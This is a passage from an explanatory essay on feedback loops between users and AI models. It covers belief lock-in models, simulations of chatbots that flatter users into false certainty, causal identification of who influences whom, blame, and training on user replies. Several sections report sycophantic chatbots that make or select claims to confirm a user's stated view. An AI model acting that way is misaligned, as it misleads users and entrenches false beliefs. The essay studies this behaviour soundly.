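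With 100 users and one assistant (*N* = 101) and both trusts at 0.1, the gain is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Under Qiu and colleagues' corollary, every agent still converges to the truth at this gain, though their numerical runs show overconfidence along the way. With both trusts at 0.09, the gain is 0.81, and the echoes of a report sum to about 4.3 times its original weight. With both at 0.11, the gain is 1.21, and after ten trips around the loop the echo alone has 6.7 times the weight of the original report, even though each agent discounts what it hears by a factor of about nine.

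The general theorem uses the spectral radius of **W**, the matrix's long-run growth factor per round. For one assistant and its users, the spectral radius is the square root of the loop gain, because a full trip around the loop takes two rounds. If the spectral radius is below 1, every agent's aggregate belief converges to μ with probability 1. If it is above 1, at least one agent's aggregate belief has zero probability of converging to μ, and with one assistant and its users, this is true of every agent.

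The printed theorem has the wrong symbol. It gives the result for μ̂, the private mean, but μ̂ is an average of independent measurements, so it approaches μ no matter how much anyone trusts anyone else. The result makes sense only for the aggregate belief, ν̂, and the proof in the appendix defines the error as ν̂ − μ.

Above the threshold, the group stops learning because the echoes of early measurements grow exponentially, while private precision grows only linearly, by one measurement per round. A new measurement soon has almost no effect on the total, and the group's belief stays close to where the early measurements happened to put it.

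Here "false" means only "not exactly μ", and the theorem does not give the size of the error. For 101 agents with both trusts at 0.11, working through the model's equations gives a typical final error of about 3 percent of the noise in a single measurement, because the loop pools many users' early evidence before beliefs stop changing. That would be accurate enough for many people. The error would be larger with much stronger trust, or if the first users had all read the same misleading article, which the model rules out by assuming independent noise.

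I think the frozen certainty is the more serious problem. The model keeps μ constant, but if funders changed their policy after the belief had locked in, years of new letters would barely move Nadia's aggregate belief.

### The lock-in simulation

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process in ordinary language, using GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, for 100 agents and the one "authority" they consulted. The agents held opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, including whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not stepping down after a second cancer diagnosis. In each round, the authority read an agent's opinion and some of the group's opinions and replied with its own view, and the agent then updated its opinion. A larger model, GPT-4.1, scored every opinion between 0 and 1.

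Opinions became less diverse on all four topics and ended near 0.1 or 0.9. On the Ginsburg question, they began in two camps with an average near 0.5 and, after 200 rounds, clustered tightly around 0.9. Individual opinions could change abruptly. One agent first held that pride had cost Ginsburg her legacy, but after a single consultation it held that her resilience justified staying on.

The prompts came close to instructing the agents to converge. They told agents that the authority had expertise in the topic, that the agents themselves were keen to update their beliefs, and that they must take an unambiguous stance and not call the issue complex. They also set each agent's trust, at levels such as "slightly elevated" or "moderately high", and told the authority to choose one of the existing beliefs. Agents received no new evidence from outside, and no model's weights changed. The ban on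 hedging may help explain why the agents converged at the extremes. A comparison with an authority that ignored the agents' opinions would show how much the loop itself contributed.

The simulation illustrates the mechanism in words, but it can't show that people behave this way. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that it simplifies how people form beliefs and how developers train models. They then looked for the effect in real chat logs.

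### Can a rational user resist flattery?

The lock-in model requires many users or a lot of trust. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a loop with one user and one conversation. The simulated user updates its beliefs exactly according to Bayes' theorem, so it has none of the laziness or wishful thinking that people often blame for delusions.

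The user starts out 50 percent sure of some claim, for instance that vaccines are safe. In each round she states an opinion, chosen at random with probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot privately draws two facts, each with a 60 percent chance of pointing towards the truth. An impartial reply reports one of them at random, while a sycophantic reply makes whichever claim about one of them would most increase her confidence in the opinion she just stated, even if that claim is false. She then updates her belief, which influences the opinion she states next. Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten, ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting, and counted how often the user became at least 99 percent sure of the falsehood.

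Each fact changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, so a user who believes the chatbot is impartial needs twelve more facts on the false side than on the true side to become 99 percent sure of the false side. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but the rate rose with sycophancy. The increase was significant even when only 10 percent of replies were sycophantic, and the rate reached one half when all of them were. In that case the user learns nothing about the world but still becomes certain of one side or the other.

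To separate the effect of flattery from that of false claims, Chandra and colleagues also tested a chatbot that made random claims regardless of what the user believed. It also misled some users, but at every setting it misled fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did. The random chatbot does not respond to the user's opinion, so the difference comes from the feedback loop.

Preventing false claims helped but did not solve the problem. Suppose the day's two true stories are a study that finds no link between vaccines and autism and a child's severe allergic reaction to a flu shot. If the user has just voiced a worry about vaccines, a sycophantic chatbot restricted to the truth will mention the allergic reaction rather than the study.

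The "ideal" user in these runs wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial. Like Nadia with her letter, she treats a source that responds to her as independent of her. Chandra and colleagues therefore added an informed user, who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how often while also learning about the claim. This user did far better. With a chatbot that could invent facts, her rate of false certainty was significantly above the impartial baseline only when between 10 and 50 percent of replies were sycophantic, because at higher rates she could tell that the chatbot was flattering her. When the chatbot could only select among true facts, her rate was significantly above the baseline at every setting from 20 percent upwards, presumably because selection is harder to detect than invention.

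Probability theory limits how often an informed user can become confident in a falsehood. A Bayesian who starts at 50 percent and whose assumptions about the chatbot are right will reach 99 percent confidence in a falsehood at most about one time in 99, averaged over the kinds of chatbot she considers possible. Informed users in the model therefore face a small increase in a small risk. Chandra and colleagues argue that small increases still matter at scale, since 0.1 percent of a billion users is a million people. But the model leaves out friends, newspapers and other chatbots, so its rates can't serve as forecasts for real users.

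*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows how flattery can make each person in a population more certain while leaving the population's average belief unchanged. In its model, a user picks a hypothesis in proportion to her current belief, and the chatbot generates examples as if that hypothesis were true. Her updated belief is the same as her original belief when averaged over the hypotheses she might have picked and the examples she might have received. Suppose everyone in a large group gives the right answer a 30 percent chance. After long conversations, about 30 percent of them will be nearly certain of the right answer and about 70 percent nearly certain of a wrong one, so the group's average belief in the right answer will still be about 30 percent.

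Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people, who had three rounds to guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. Of the people who received further examples from an unmodified GPT-5.1, 5.9 percent found it, compared with 29.5 percent of those who saw random sets of even numbers. Average confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100 in the first group and fell by 56.8 in the second. The results only partly support the idea, because the difference in success rates between people shown examples chosen to confirm their guesses (8.4 percent) and people shown examples chosen to contradict them (14.1 percent) was not statistically significant. The experiment also covered only a short conversation and did not retrain the model.

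### How well do the assumptions hold?

If trust stays fixed, the lock-in threshold becomes easier to cross as *N* grows. With a million users, both trusts need to be only about 0.001. But Qiu and colleagues warn in a footnote that people tend to reduce their trust as groups get larger. They suggest that a poll of five million people may sway a reader less than a conversation with five friends.

How much trust lock-in requires depends on whether the assistant adds up the evidence from its users or averages it. If it gives each user a weight of 1/(*N* − 1), the weights total one and the gain is λ2, however many users there are. Lock-in then requires people to trust the assistant's belief more than their own. If every additional user makes the assistant more certain, as in the original model, modest trust is enough. Counting more people as more evidence would be right if they were independent,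 but the loop makes them less so. Nobody has measured λ1 for a real assistant, so it isn't clear which version is closer to the truth.

A loop that only averages views can still mislead people. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who repeatedly average their contacts' views with the output of an AI that itself averages people's views. All the weights add up to one, so certainty can't grow without limit and everyone always reaches a consensus. The consensus can still be wrong, because some people's initial information counts for too much. In a version with a majority and a minority who mostly talk among themselves, a fast-updating AI feeds the majority's excess influence back to everyone. Above a certain updating speed, essentially no choice of training weights reliably improves on having no AI across the range of social networks and levels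 of reliance on the AI that the paper considers. With slower updating, some choices do. Separate AIs, each trained on the group that knows a given topic, improved learning at any speed.

People also differ in how much they trust an assistant and in how much it learns from them. In an extension of the lock-in model, the gain is the sum, over all users, of the product of these two quantities. A person who opts out of training therefore adds nothing to the gain, however much she trusts the assistant, but she still receives the belief that the other users have locked in.

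Qiu and colleagues name fact-checking as a force against lock-in but leave open how it interacts with the loop. Their formula partly answers this, because the threshold for lock-in does not depend on the measurement noise, σ². If people check more facts and simply add what they find to their other evidence, the group locks in at the same level of trust as before. The extra checking makes the final belief more accurate but no easier to correct. Checking prevents lock-in only if people who catch the assistant in a mistake then trust it less. Trust can vary in the extended version of the model, but that version does not make it fall after an error.

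Another remedy is to keep track of where each report came from. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes a test in which an AI's report returns through one to three simulated people who add no new evidence, with more repeats when the AI's confidence and the people's trust are high. Training models to take account of a report's origin reduced drift and related errors by 65 to 77 percent in Qwen models and by 79 to 91 percent in Phi models. This is good evidence that double counting can be corrected when a report's origin is known. But an assistant may not know the origin, since when Nadia tells it that funders dislike running costs, she probably won't mention that she got the idea from the assistant.

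Assistants also learn from sources other than their users, such as textbooks and code tests. In the lock-in model, giving the assistant extra evidence, like fact-checking, lowers the gain only if it displaces some of the weight on users. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) models that displacement directly. If a share *a* of the training data comes from outside the loop, the gain is multiplied by (1 − *a*).

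In the agreement example with ε = 1.1, replacing a tenth of users' data with outside data that favour a level of 1 lowers the gain to 0.99. The loop then converges, but to a level of 100. With half the data from outside, it settles at about 2.2. A small share of outside data can therefore make a runaway loop converge and still leave it far from where users started.

The gain is the number a company would most want to know, and in the simplest models three successive versions of an assistant are enough to calculate it. Hardt shows that the gain is the ratio of the second change to the first. If an assistant's level of agreement goes from 1 to 2.1 to 3.31, the changes are 1.1 and 1.21, so the gain is 1.1. The method assumes that nothing else changed between versions. Hardt also shows that if users' underlying tastes or the strength of their reactions shift, the ratio reflects both those shifts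 and the feedback.

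## Why outcomes are hard to assign to the user or the assistant

Hardt's ratio measures the gain of the whole loop, which combines the assistant's effect on its users with their effect on the assistant. A gain of 0.12 could come from an assistant that copies people closely but hardly sways them, or from a persuasive one that hardly adapts. Attributing an outcome means working out how much of it the user caused, how much the assistant caused, and how much required both. This requires measuring each effect separately, which records of ordinary use rarely allow.

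### A loop in two equations

Suppose a researcher collects many conversations and scores how convinced each user ends up of some idea (*u*) and how strongly the assistant agrees with it (*a*), both as distances from the average. In Nadia's case, the idea is that funders dislike paying for running costs. The two scores depend on each other:

*u* = *b*·*a* + *e*

*a* = *c*·*u* + *f*

Here *b* is how much one unit of agreement raises the user's conviction, and *c* is how much one unit of conviction raises the assistant's agreement. The terms *e* and *f* cover everything else that affects the user's conviction (such as a rejection letter) and the assistant's agreement (such as new instructions from the company), respectively. As an invented example, let *b* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.6, and let *e* and *f* be independent, each with a variance of 1.

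The obvious way to estimate *b* is regression, which finds the straight line that best predicts *u* from *a*. With these numbers, the slope of the line is

(*b* + *c*)/(1 + *c*²) = 0.8/1.36 ≈ 0.59

which is about three times the true effect. The slope is too steep because strong agreement is often a sign that the user was already convinced and the assistant followed. Even if the assistant had no effect at all (*b* = 0), the slope would be 0.6/1.36, or about 0.44.

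The estimate can also be too low. If the assistant pushes back harder against more convinced users, so that *c* = −0.6, the slope is about −0.29. Agreement then appears to lower conviction, although its true effect is still 0.2.

Collecting more conversations doesn't help. The data supply the variance of *u*, the variance of *a* and the covariance between them, but the researcher has four unknowns, because the variances of *e* and *f* are unknown too. If *e* and *f* follow the normal bell curve, each of these accounts fits the data equally well:

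| Account | *b* | *c* | Variance of *e* | Variance of *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each influences the other | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the user influences the assistant | 0 | 0.77 | 1.34 | 0.96 |
| Only the assistant influences the user | 0.59 | 0 | 0.74 | 1.76 |

*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) makes the general point that a larger sample gives a better estimate of the data's distribution but can't show which explanation is right when several would produce the same distribution.

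Ni also reviews a partial solution. If *e* and *f* are independent and don't follow a bell curve, the shapes of their distributions narrow the possibilities to two pairs of values for *b* and *c*. In the example, the second pair is *b* ≈ 1.67 and *c* = 5, for a gain of about 8.3, so a researcher can rule it out by assuming that the loop settles down. But this simple form of the method fails if a hidden factor affects both the user and the assistant, such as a news story that the user reads and the assistant finds through web search.

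### Simultaneity and closed-loop identification

Economists call this problem simultaneity. Trygve Haavelmo analysed a pair of equations like these in 1943, and *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) credits that work with the first fully clear demonstration that ordinary regression gives biased estimates in such systems. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, explains that for Haavelmo a coefficient like *b* is different from the regression slope and describes what would happen in an experiment where someone, such as a government, set one of the variables directly. So *b* = 0.2 is a claim about what users would do if a researcher controlled the assistant's agreement, whether or not anyone runs the experiment.

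The standard textbook case is supply and demand. Price affects how much people buy and how much producers sell, and the observed price and quantity are where the two curves meet. Reed College's *Section 11 Simultaneous Equations* shows that we cannot estimate either curve from these data if only unobserved shocks move the curves. But if buyers' incomes affect demand and not supply, changes in income trace out the supply curve. Similarly, changes in rainfall trace out the demand curve if rainfall affects only supply. If income also affects supply, the estimate of the supply curve is invalid, even though the data and calculation are the same.

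An outside push of this kind would work for assistants too. If a company's new instructions raise *f* by 1, agreement rises by 1.14 and conviction by 0.23 once the loop settles. Dividing the rise in conviction by the rise in agreement gives 0.2, the true *b*. This works only if the instructions affect the user's conviction solely through the assistant's agreement. If they also make the assistant better informed, the ratio mixes the effect of agreement with the effect of better information.

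Engineers call their version of this problem closed-loop identification: learning how a process responds to its controls while a regulator keeps adjusting those controls in response to the process. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, note that engineers often can't switch the regulator off because of safety or production requirements, and that in economic and biological systems the feedback may be part of the system itself. The main difficulty, according to Enqvist in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, is that the regulator has reacted to past disturbances, so its adjustments are correlated with them.

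In one example from Gustavsson and colleagues, a standard correlation-based method returns the inverse of the regulator's rule instead of a description of the process. The same thing happens in the two-equation loop if only the user moves the assistant (*f* = 0). The regression slope is then 1/*c*, or about 1.67, whatever the value of *b*. A researcher who interpreted this slope as persuasion would have measured the reciprocal of the assistant's tendency to follow the user.

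Another of their examples shows that knowing the order of events may not be enough. Adapted to a conversation, it looks like this:

*u*_t = *r*·*u*_(t−1) + *b*·*a*_(t−1) + *e*_t

The new quantity, *r*, is how much of the user's conviction carries over from one turn to the next without the assistant's influence. Suppose the assistant follows the fixed rule *a*_t = *c*·*u*_t. Substituting this into the equation gives a total carryover rate of *r* + *bc*. Even if we know *c* exactly, we can recover only this total from the log, not *r* and *b* separately. For example, if *r* = 0.5, *b* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.6, the total is 0.62, but a user with *r* = 0.62 whom the assistant doesn't influence at all would leave the same log.

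Gustavsson and colleagues point out that switching between two regulators solves this. If the company replaces the assistant with one for which *c* = 0.1, the total falls from 0.62 to 0.52. Since *c* fell by 0.5 and the total fell by 0.10, *b* is 0.2.

The engineers found that suitable methods give correct estimates in many closed loops, and that feedback doesn't necessarily make those estimates less accurate. Enqvist writes that for one such method the data must be informative, for instance because an outside signal varies enough, and the researcher's model must be flexible enough to describe both the process and the noise. The second condition is much harder to meet for a person than for a boiler, since the "noise" in Nadia's conviction includes the influence of her trustees, her funders and everything else she reads.

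### The part that only both can cause

Now suppose the researcher does know *b* and *c*. A rejection letter raises Nadia's conviction by one unit, so the assistant agrees more strongly by 0.6, which raises her conviction by another 0.12. The next trip round the loop adds 0.0144, and so on. Her conviction ends up at

1/(1 − *bc*) = 1/0.88 ≈ 1.14

The letter alone accounts for 1. The other 0.14 exists only because the assistant and Nadia follow each other, and all of it would disappear if either stopped. If we credit each link with the amount that would disappear without it, each gets the whole 0.14, and the two shares add up to 200 percent.

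Someone could divide the 0.14 equally, or in proportion to *b* and *c*, which would put a quarter on Nadia's readiness to follow and three quarters on the assistant's. The equations give no reason to prefer either rule. The rule that seems more natural, assigning everything to whoever started it, depends on where the record begins. Here the letter came first, but Nadia may have read it as a verdict on running costs because of something the assistant wrote a month earlier. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) describes a related result from Iwasaki and Simon's work on physical systems, in which the same equilibrium law gives different causal orders depending on which variables the analyst treats as external.

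The disputed share of Nadia's final conviction is easier to settle. It equals the loop gain, *bc*. At a gain of 0.12, 12 percent of her conviction is in dispute, and most of it came from the letter. At a gain of 0.9, 90 percent is in dispute.

Halving either *b* or *c* would shrink the extra from 0.14 to about 0.06. So a company can calculate how much a less agreeable assistant would help without knowing what share of the original outcome was the assistant's fault.

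Some economists doubt that the equations can be interpreted separately. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* includes the argument that a single equation in such a system does not describe an independent cause and response, because all the equations determine the variables jointly. This is less of a problem for conversations, where people and assistants take turns. Their influence on each other looks simultaneous because the whole conversation is scored at once, and a log of individual messages would show the order. Even with such a log, a second trip round the loop would still depend on both the user's influence on the assistant and the assistant's influence on the user.

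### Why assistants are harder than the example

The example has one user and one assistant, but retraining usually pools data from many users. Suppose a company gives half of its users a blunter assistant for three months, then trains a single new model on everyone's ratings. Comparing the two halves during those three months can show how bluntness affects people. After that, both halves use a model trained partly on ratings from people the experiment changed, so the users who didn't get the blunter assistant are no longer a clean comparison group.

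Pooling also makes it hard to assign a change in the model to any one user, since each person's ratings hardly matter alone.

The values of *b* and *c* can change when a company updates its model. A change is useful if researchers know about it, as the switch between regulators showed. Otherwise, they may treat data from two different assistants as data from one. Researchers who obtain chat logs can't always tell which model the person was using. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied logs from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots, and the model was unknown for eight of them.

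Users also choose when to ask, what to ask and whether to accept the answer. Nadia is more likely to ask about a second building in a week when she already wants one, so the people who discuss an idea with an assistant are not a random sample of people who might hold it. These choices can also interfere with experiments. Someone randomly assigned a blunt reply can ask again until they get a kinder one, or try a different assistant, so the replies they read are no longer random. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing people by the assistant they were assigned, regardless of what they read, but this measures the effect of being offered a blunt assistant rather than of reading blunt replies.

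Finally, companies hold most of the records. Pedreschi and colleagues observe that studies of recommenders are hard to reproduce because platforms own the data, and that controlled experiments need direct access to both the users and the system. Research on assistants faces the same problems, and chats are often private. People can donate their own logs, but those who do may differ from other users. Most participants in the study by Mehta and colleagues came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them.

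### Designs that isolate one direction

Each of the following designs can answer part of the question. Only the fourth and the last can cover a full round of retraining, and both need a company's cooperation.

| Design | What it can isolate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise the assistant's behaviour | The assistant's effect on users | How users then change the assistant |
| Send an assistant the same request with different stated opinions | Users' effect on replies within a conversation | Whether the replies change anyone |
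| Compare users before and after a model release | The assistant's effect on users in ordinary use | What else changed at the same time |
| Randomise groups of users and train a separate model on each group's data | The full loop through retraining | Effects that take longer than the trial |
| Test which side's messages predict the other's | The order of changes, and how well each predicts the other | Hidden causes of both |
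| Compare checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training | The effect of training data on the model | Whether earlier replies had changed the people who supplied the data |
| Record output, reaction and retraining at each round | The sequence of changes on both sides | Causes, unless something also varied from outside |

Randomisation recovers *b* because it replaces the assistant's equation. If a researcher sets the assistant's agreement at random, it no longer depends on how convinced the user was, and regressing *u* on *a* gives 0.2. Ni explains that fixing one variable in this way breaks the return path. The experiment therefore measures one link without the loop, so its estimate excludes the extra 0.14.

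A researcher can study the loop itself by randomising the rule the assistant follows rather than its individual replies. Some people would get an assistant that responds to their opinions, and others one that ignores those opinions. In the example, the variance of users' conviction would be 1.34 in the first group and 1.04 in the second. Chandra and colleagues made a similar comparison in their simulation by replacing the sycophantic chatbot with one that made claims at random.

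Within a conversation, the effect of users on replies is much easier to measure than the reverse. Because an assistant is software, a researcher can send it the same question a thousand times, starting afresh each time and changing only how convinced the user sounds, but can't return Nadia to the state she was in before she read a reply.

For some outcomes, researchers cannot ethically randomise what people read. Mehta and colleagues consider a controlled experiment the best way to find out whether chatbots worsen delusions, but they write that running one would be unethical. Researchers instead have to use changes that happen anyway, such as model releases. A release works as a natural experiment if it changes the assistant but not its users' circumstances. Ni stresses that researchers who compare periods or groups have to specify what changed and what stayed the same. In the turn-by-turn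 example, suppose the new version follows users less (*c* falls from 0.6 to 0.1) and is also twice as persuasive (*b* rises from 0.2 to 0.4). The total carry-over becomes 0.54, and the earlier calculation gives a *b* of 0.16, which is wrong for both versions.

Publicity about a release can change users directly, and people who dislike the new version may leave. If the company gives the new version to a randomly chosen tenth of its users a few weeks before everyone else, comparing the two groups during those weeks is a real experiment.

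When there is no outside source of variation, researchers can fall back on time order. One series "Granger-causes" another (the term is named after the economist Clive Granger) if its past values improve predictions of the other beyond what the other's own past provides. An assistant's messages Granger-cause a user's if they help predict the user's next message even after accounting for the user's earlier ones. Mehta and colleagues used this idea to separate four pathways of influence in chat logs, but warned that it measures statistical dependence over time and that hidden causes can make its results misleading.

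Suppose someone who has barely slept for a week starts hinting that a neighbour is spying on them. The researcher's labels don't capture the hints, but the assistant picks up on them and states the idea outright. The user then states it too. In the labelled record, the assistant's message comes first and predicts the user's, even if the user would have said the same thing anyway.

The test can also miss real influence, even though Mehta and colleagues describe dependence over time as necessary, though not sufficient, for causal influence. When an assistant follows the fixed rule *a*_t = *c*·*u*_t, its messages contain no information beyond the user's own history. They therefore don't improve the prediction, and the test detects no influence even though *b* is 0.2. Random variation in the assistant's replies helps the researcher because it produces some agreement that the user's past doesn't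 explain.

When researchers compare checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, they can control the training data exactly, which they usually can't do. They can give each copy the same prompts to see how the model's behaviour changed during training, as some studies of sycophancy do. To attribute the change to users' data, they also need a copy trained without those data. Even then, the comparison doesn't show whether people had learned from an earlier model to give the ratings they gave.

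Pedreschi and colleagues call for records of what the system recommended, how users reacted, and how the company retrained the system on those reactions. They argue that such data would let researchers study causation in both directions. For an assistant, the records would cover the reply, the user's next message or rating, and the training run that used it, each with a date and a model version. This would solve the problem of unknown updates. But the three accounts of the two-equation loop all fit the same complete set of scores, so even perfect records work best alongside some deliberate variation. Outside researchers could introduce that variation through special software interfaces, which Pedreschi and colleagues also suggest, for changing a system's settings and setting up control groups.

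### Causes, blame and liability

Causing an outcome is different from deserving blame for it. The rejection letter caused most of Nadia's conviction, but the funder who sent it did nothing wrong. Judgements of moral responsibility usually also consider what people knew, could have foreseen and could have done differently.

People can correctly identify what caused a failure and still blame the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator can take the blame when an automated system they barely controlled fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

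One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. After a fault shut down the reactor, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Operators believed there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

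Elish agrees that the operators' actions made the accident worse. But the control room had no direct display of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident. With a better display or an earlier repair, the accident might also have been minor. The headlines focused on the operators' mistake, which was one of several necessary causes.

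With an AI assistant, the nearest human is the user. If Nadia signs a five-year lease on a one-year grant after an assistant has praised the plan, the company can point out that she made the decision. She has more control than the operators had, because she can look up when the grant ends. But she can't see that the assistant praises plans partly because many other people rewarded praise, or that a recent update made it more agreeable.

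People can also blame the assistant too much. Someone who ignored its clear warning might later claim that "the AI told me to". The assistant can't pay damages or feel remorse, so blaming it may distract from the person who used it and the people who chose its reward signal.

The company has more control over the loop than Nadia does. She can lower only her own *b*, by checking more and trusting less. The company can lower *c* for everyone in one release, and it can look for patterns across all its users that no single user could notice. This is a good reason to hold the company responsible for how strongly its assistant follows people, even if nobody can prove how much that contributed to one person's decision.

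Lawsuits over chatbots have begun to raise these questions, and courts have to decide them without waiting for an estimate of *b* and *c*. In many legal systems, courts ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, and the answer can be no for several parties at once. They also consider duties, foreseeability and the injured person's own carelessness, and some can divide the damages by percentage. If a court made a company 70 percent liable for a harm, that figure would be a judgement about fault, not a measurement of how much of the harm the assistant caused.

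## Experiments that train models on user interactions

Training experiments give a fairly clean measure of *c*, how strongly an assistant follows its users, because researchers control the data. The user data usually comes from saved conversations with people or from other AI models playing users. Saved conversations can't change in response to the new model, and simulated users mostly follow a script, so these experiments provide very little evidence about *b*, the assistant's effect on people.

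### Learning from the user's next message

When a user asks an assistant to make a draft "shorter, and say it the way a tenant would", the next draft may improve, but the model's weights stay the same. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* describes a way to update the weights from such exchanges without ratings or a separate reward signal. In this method, called self-distillation, the model rescores its own reply after seeing the user's next message.

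Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With *x* for the conversation so far, *y* for the reply and *o* for the user's next message, the training signal for the *i*-th token is

*A*_i = log [ π_θ(*y*_i | *x*, *o*, *y*_<i) / π_θ(*y*_i | *x*, *y*_<i) ]

where *y*_<i means the tokens that came before it in the reply. The bottom of the fraction is the probability the model gives the token without knowing how the user reacted. For the top, the researchers add the user's next message to the prompt, tell the model to use it as guidance, and look up the probability of the same token again. If the token has become more likely, *A*_i is positive and training raises its probability in future. If it has become less likely, training lowers it.

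In the paper's example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The assistant replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.6 before seeing the objection and 0.03 after. The signal for the comma is log(0.03/0.6), or about −3, so the model becomes much less likely to continue after "YES". If the probability of "YES" goes from 0.7 to 0.8, the signal for it is only about 0.13. The user never mentioned the comma; the model located the mistake using the same ability that lets it revise a draft within a conversation.

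Unrelated messages have little effect. When a simple request for an email was followed by "What is 27*4?", the signals were close to zero throughout. They were occasionally slightly positive, which suggests that a change of subject sometimes works as mild approval. A user who gives up on a bad answer and moves on could therefore slightly reinforce that answer.

The main experiment used about 14,000 real conversations, which supplied around 50,000 sets of context, reply and next message. They came from a selection of the public WildChat logs that keeps roughly 3 percent of the conversations, chosen because people in them reacted to the replies. Two of the four models that the researchers trained, Qwen3-8B and the smaller Qwen3-4B, scored as follows:

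| Test | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general replies) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 37.9 | 46.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
| ArenaHard, hard prompts (maths and code) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 58.1 | 58.0 |

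Imitating the logged replies can't explain the gains, because training Qwen3-4B to imitate them cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. The results also depended on the choice of conversations. When trained on a random sample of WildChat, Qwen3-8B reached only 50.7 on AlpacaEval and fell from 14.0 to 13.4 on hard prompts.

Real users' messages can modestly improve a model even when nobody has labelled them. But AlpacaEval and ArenaHard use another AI model to judge the replies. None of the five tests measures sycophancy, so they could have missed a model becoming more flattering as it became more useful.

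Adapting to a single user was much faster. In another test, Qwen3-8B simulated a user who wanted concise, casual summaries suitable for beginners, and also served as the judge. It preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the original in over 85 percent of comparisons after 50 interactions, and in over 95 percent after 200. When the researchers reversed the user's preference after 250 interactions, the trained model soon changed its style to match. Using the same model as user and judge probably made the preference easier to satisfy, but the results still show that *c* can be large for matters of style. The test can't show whether a real person would have grown used to casual summaries, because the researchers decided when the preference changed.

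### What the method maximises

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* also contains a proposition that, under idealised assumptions, the method maximises the user's "latent reward", a hidden score *r*(*x*, *y*) for how much this user values the reply. The first assumption is that people choose their next message according to how rewarding it makes the exchange:

*p*(*o* | *x*, *y*) = *p*(*o* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*, *o*)) / *Z*(*x*, *y*)

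Here *p*(*o* | *x*) is how likely the message was before the reply, *r*(*x*, *y*, *o*) is the value of the exchange if it continues with *o*, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. The second assumption is that the model treats the next message as a perfect Bayesian would, favouring whichever replies make that message most likely. The signal for a whole reply then equals log [*p*(*o* | *x*, *y*) / *p*(*o* | *x*)]. Substituting the first assumption and averaging over the messages the user might send gives

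average signal = *r*(*x*, *y*) − log *Z*(*x*, *y*)

The paper describes the last term as a normalisation, but *Z* depends on the reply, so it doesn't cancel when the method compares two replies. Suppose a user can say only "thanks" or "no", each equally likely beforehand. She values reply A at 2 whichever word she says, and reply B at 0. Log *Z* is then 2 for A and 0 for B, so both replies get a signal of zero although she much prefers A. Under these assumptions, the average signal measures how far a reply shifts what the user says next, so a reply that reliably leads to "no" scores as well as one that reliably leads to "thanks".

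The real method avoids this problem by prompting the model to use the next message as guidance, so a complaint counts against the reply that provoked it. Under the second assumption, a complaint would instead favour replies that tend to cause complaints. The proposition is therefore a weak explanation of why the method works, and the benchmark results are better evidence that it does.

A second difficulty would remain even if the proposition held exactly. The reward *r* is that of the current user, whom earlier versions of the assistant may have changed. Suppose the assistant praises Nadia's plan to sign the five-year lease and she replies, "But the grant ends next year." Given that message, the words of praise become less likely, and training discourages them. A year later, after many encouraging replies from the assistant, she answers the same praise with "Great, draft the announcement",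 and training reinforces it. The method infers her reward correctly both times. Each update fits a target that the previous update changed, as in the retraining model of Perdomo and colleagues, and the formula has no term that would reveal this.

Papers on the method also describe this risk. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* acknowledges that follow-up messages may reward evasive or misleading behaviour, and that the signal alone does not distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to steer the model. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) warns that personalised models could fall into a loop of this kind, but does not measure how often this happens. It recommends that systems treat adapting to a preference and endorsing a claim as separate things.

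### Which feedback should last

Self-distillation uses the whole user message at once, although one message can contain a correction, a personal preference and a new request. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* proposes separating these parts and letting each influence the model in a different way.

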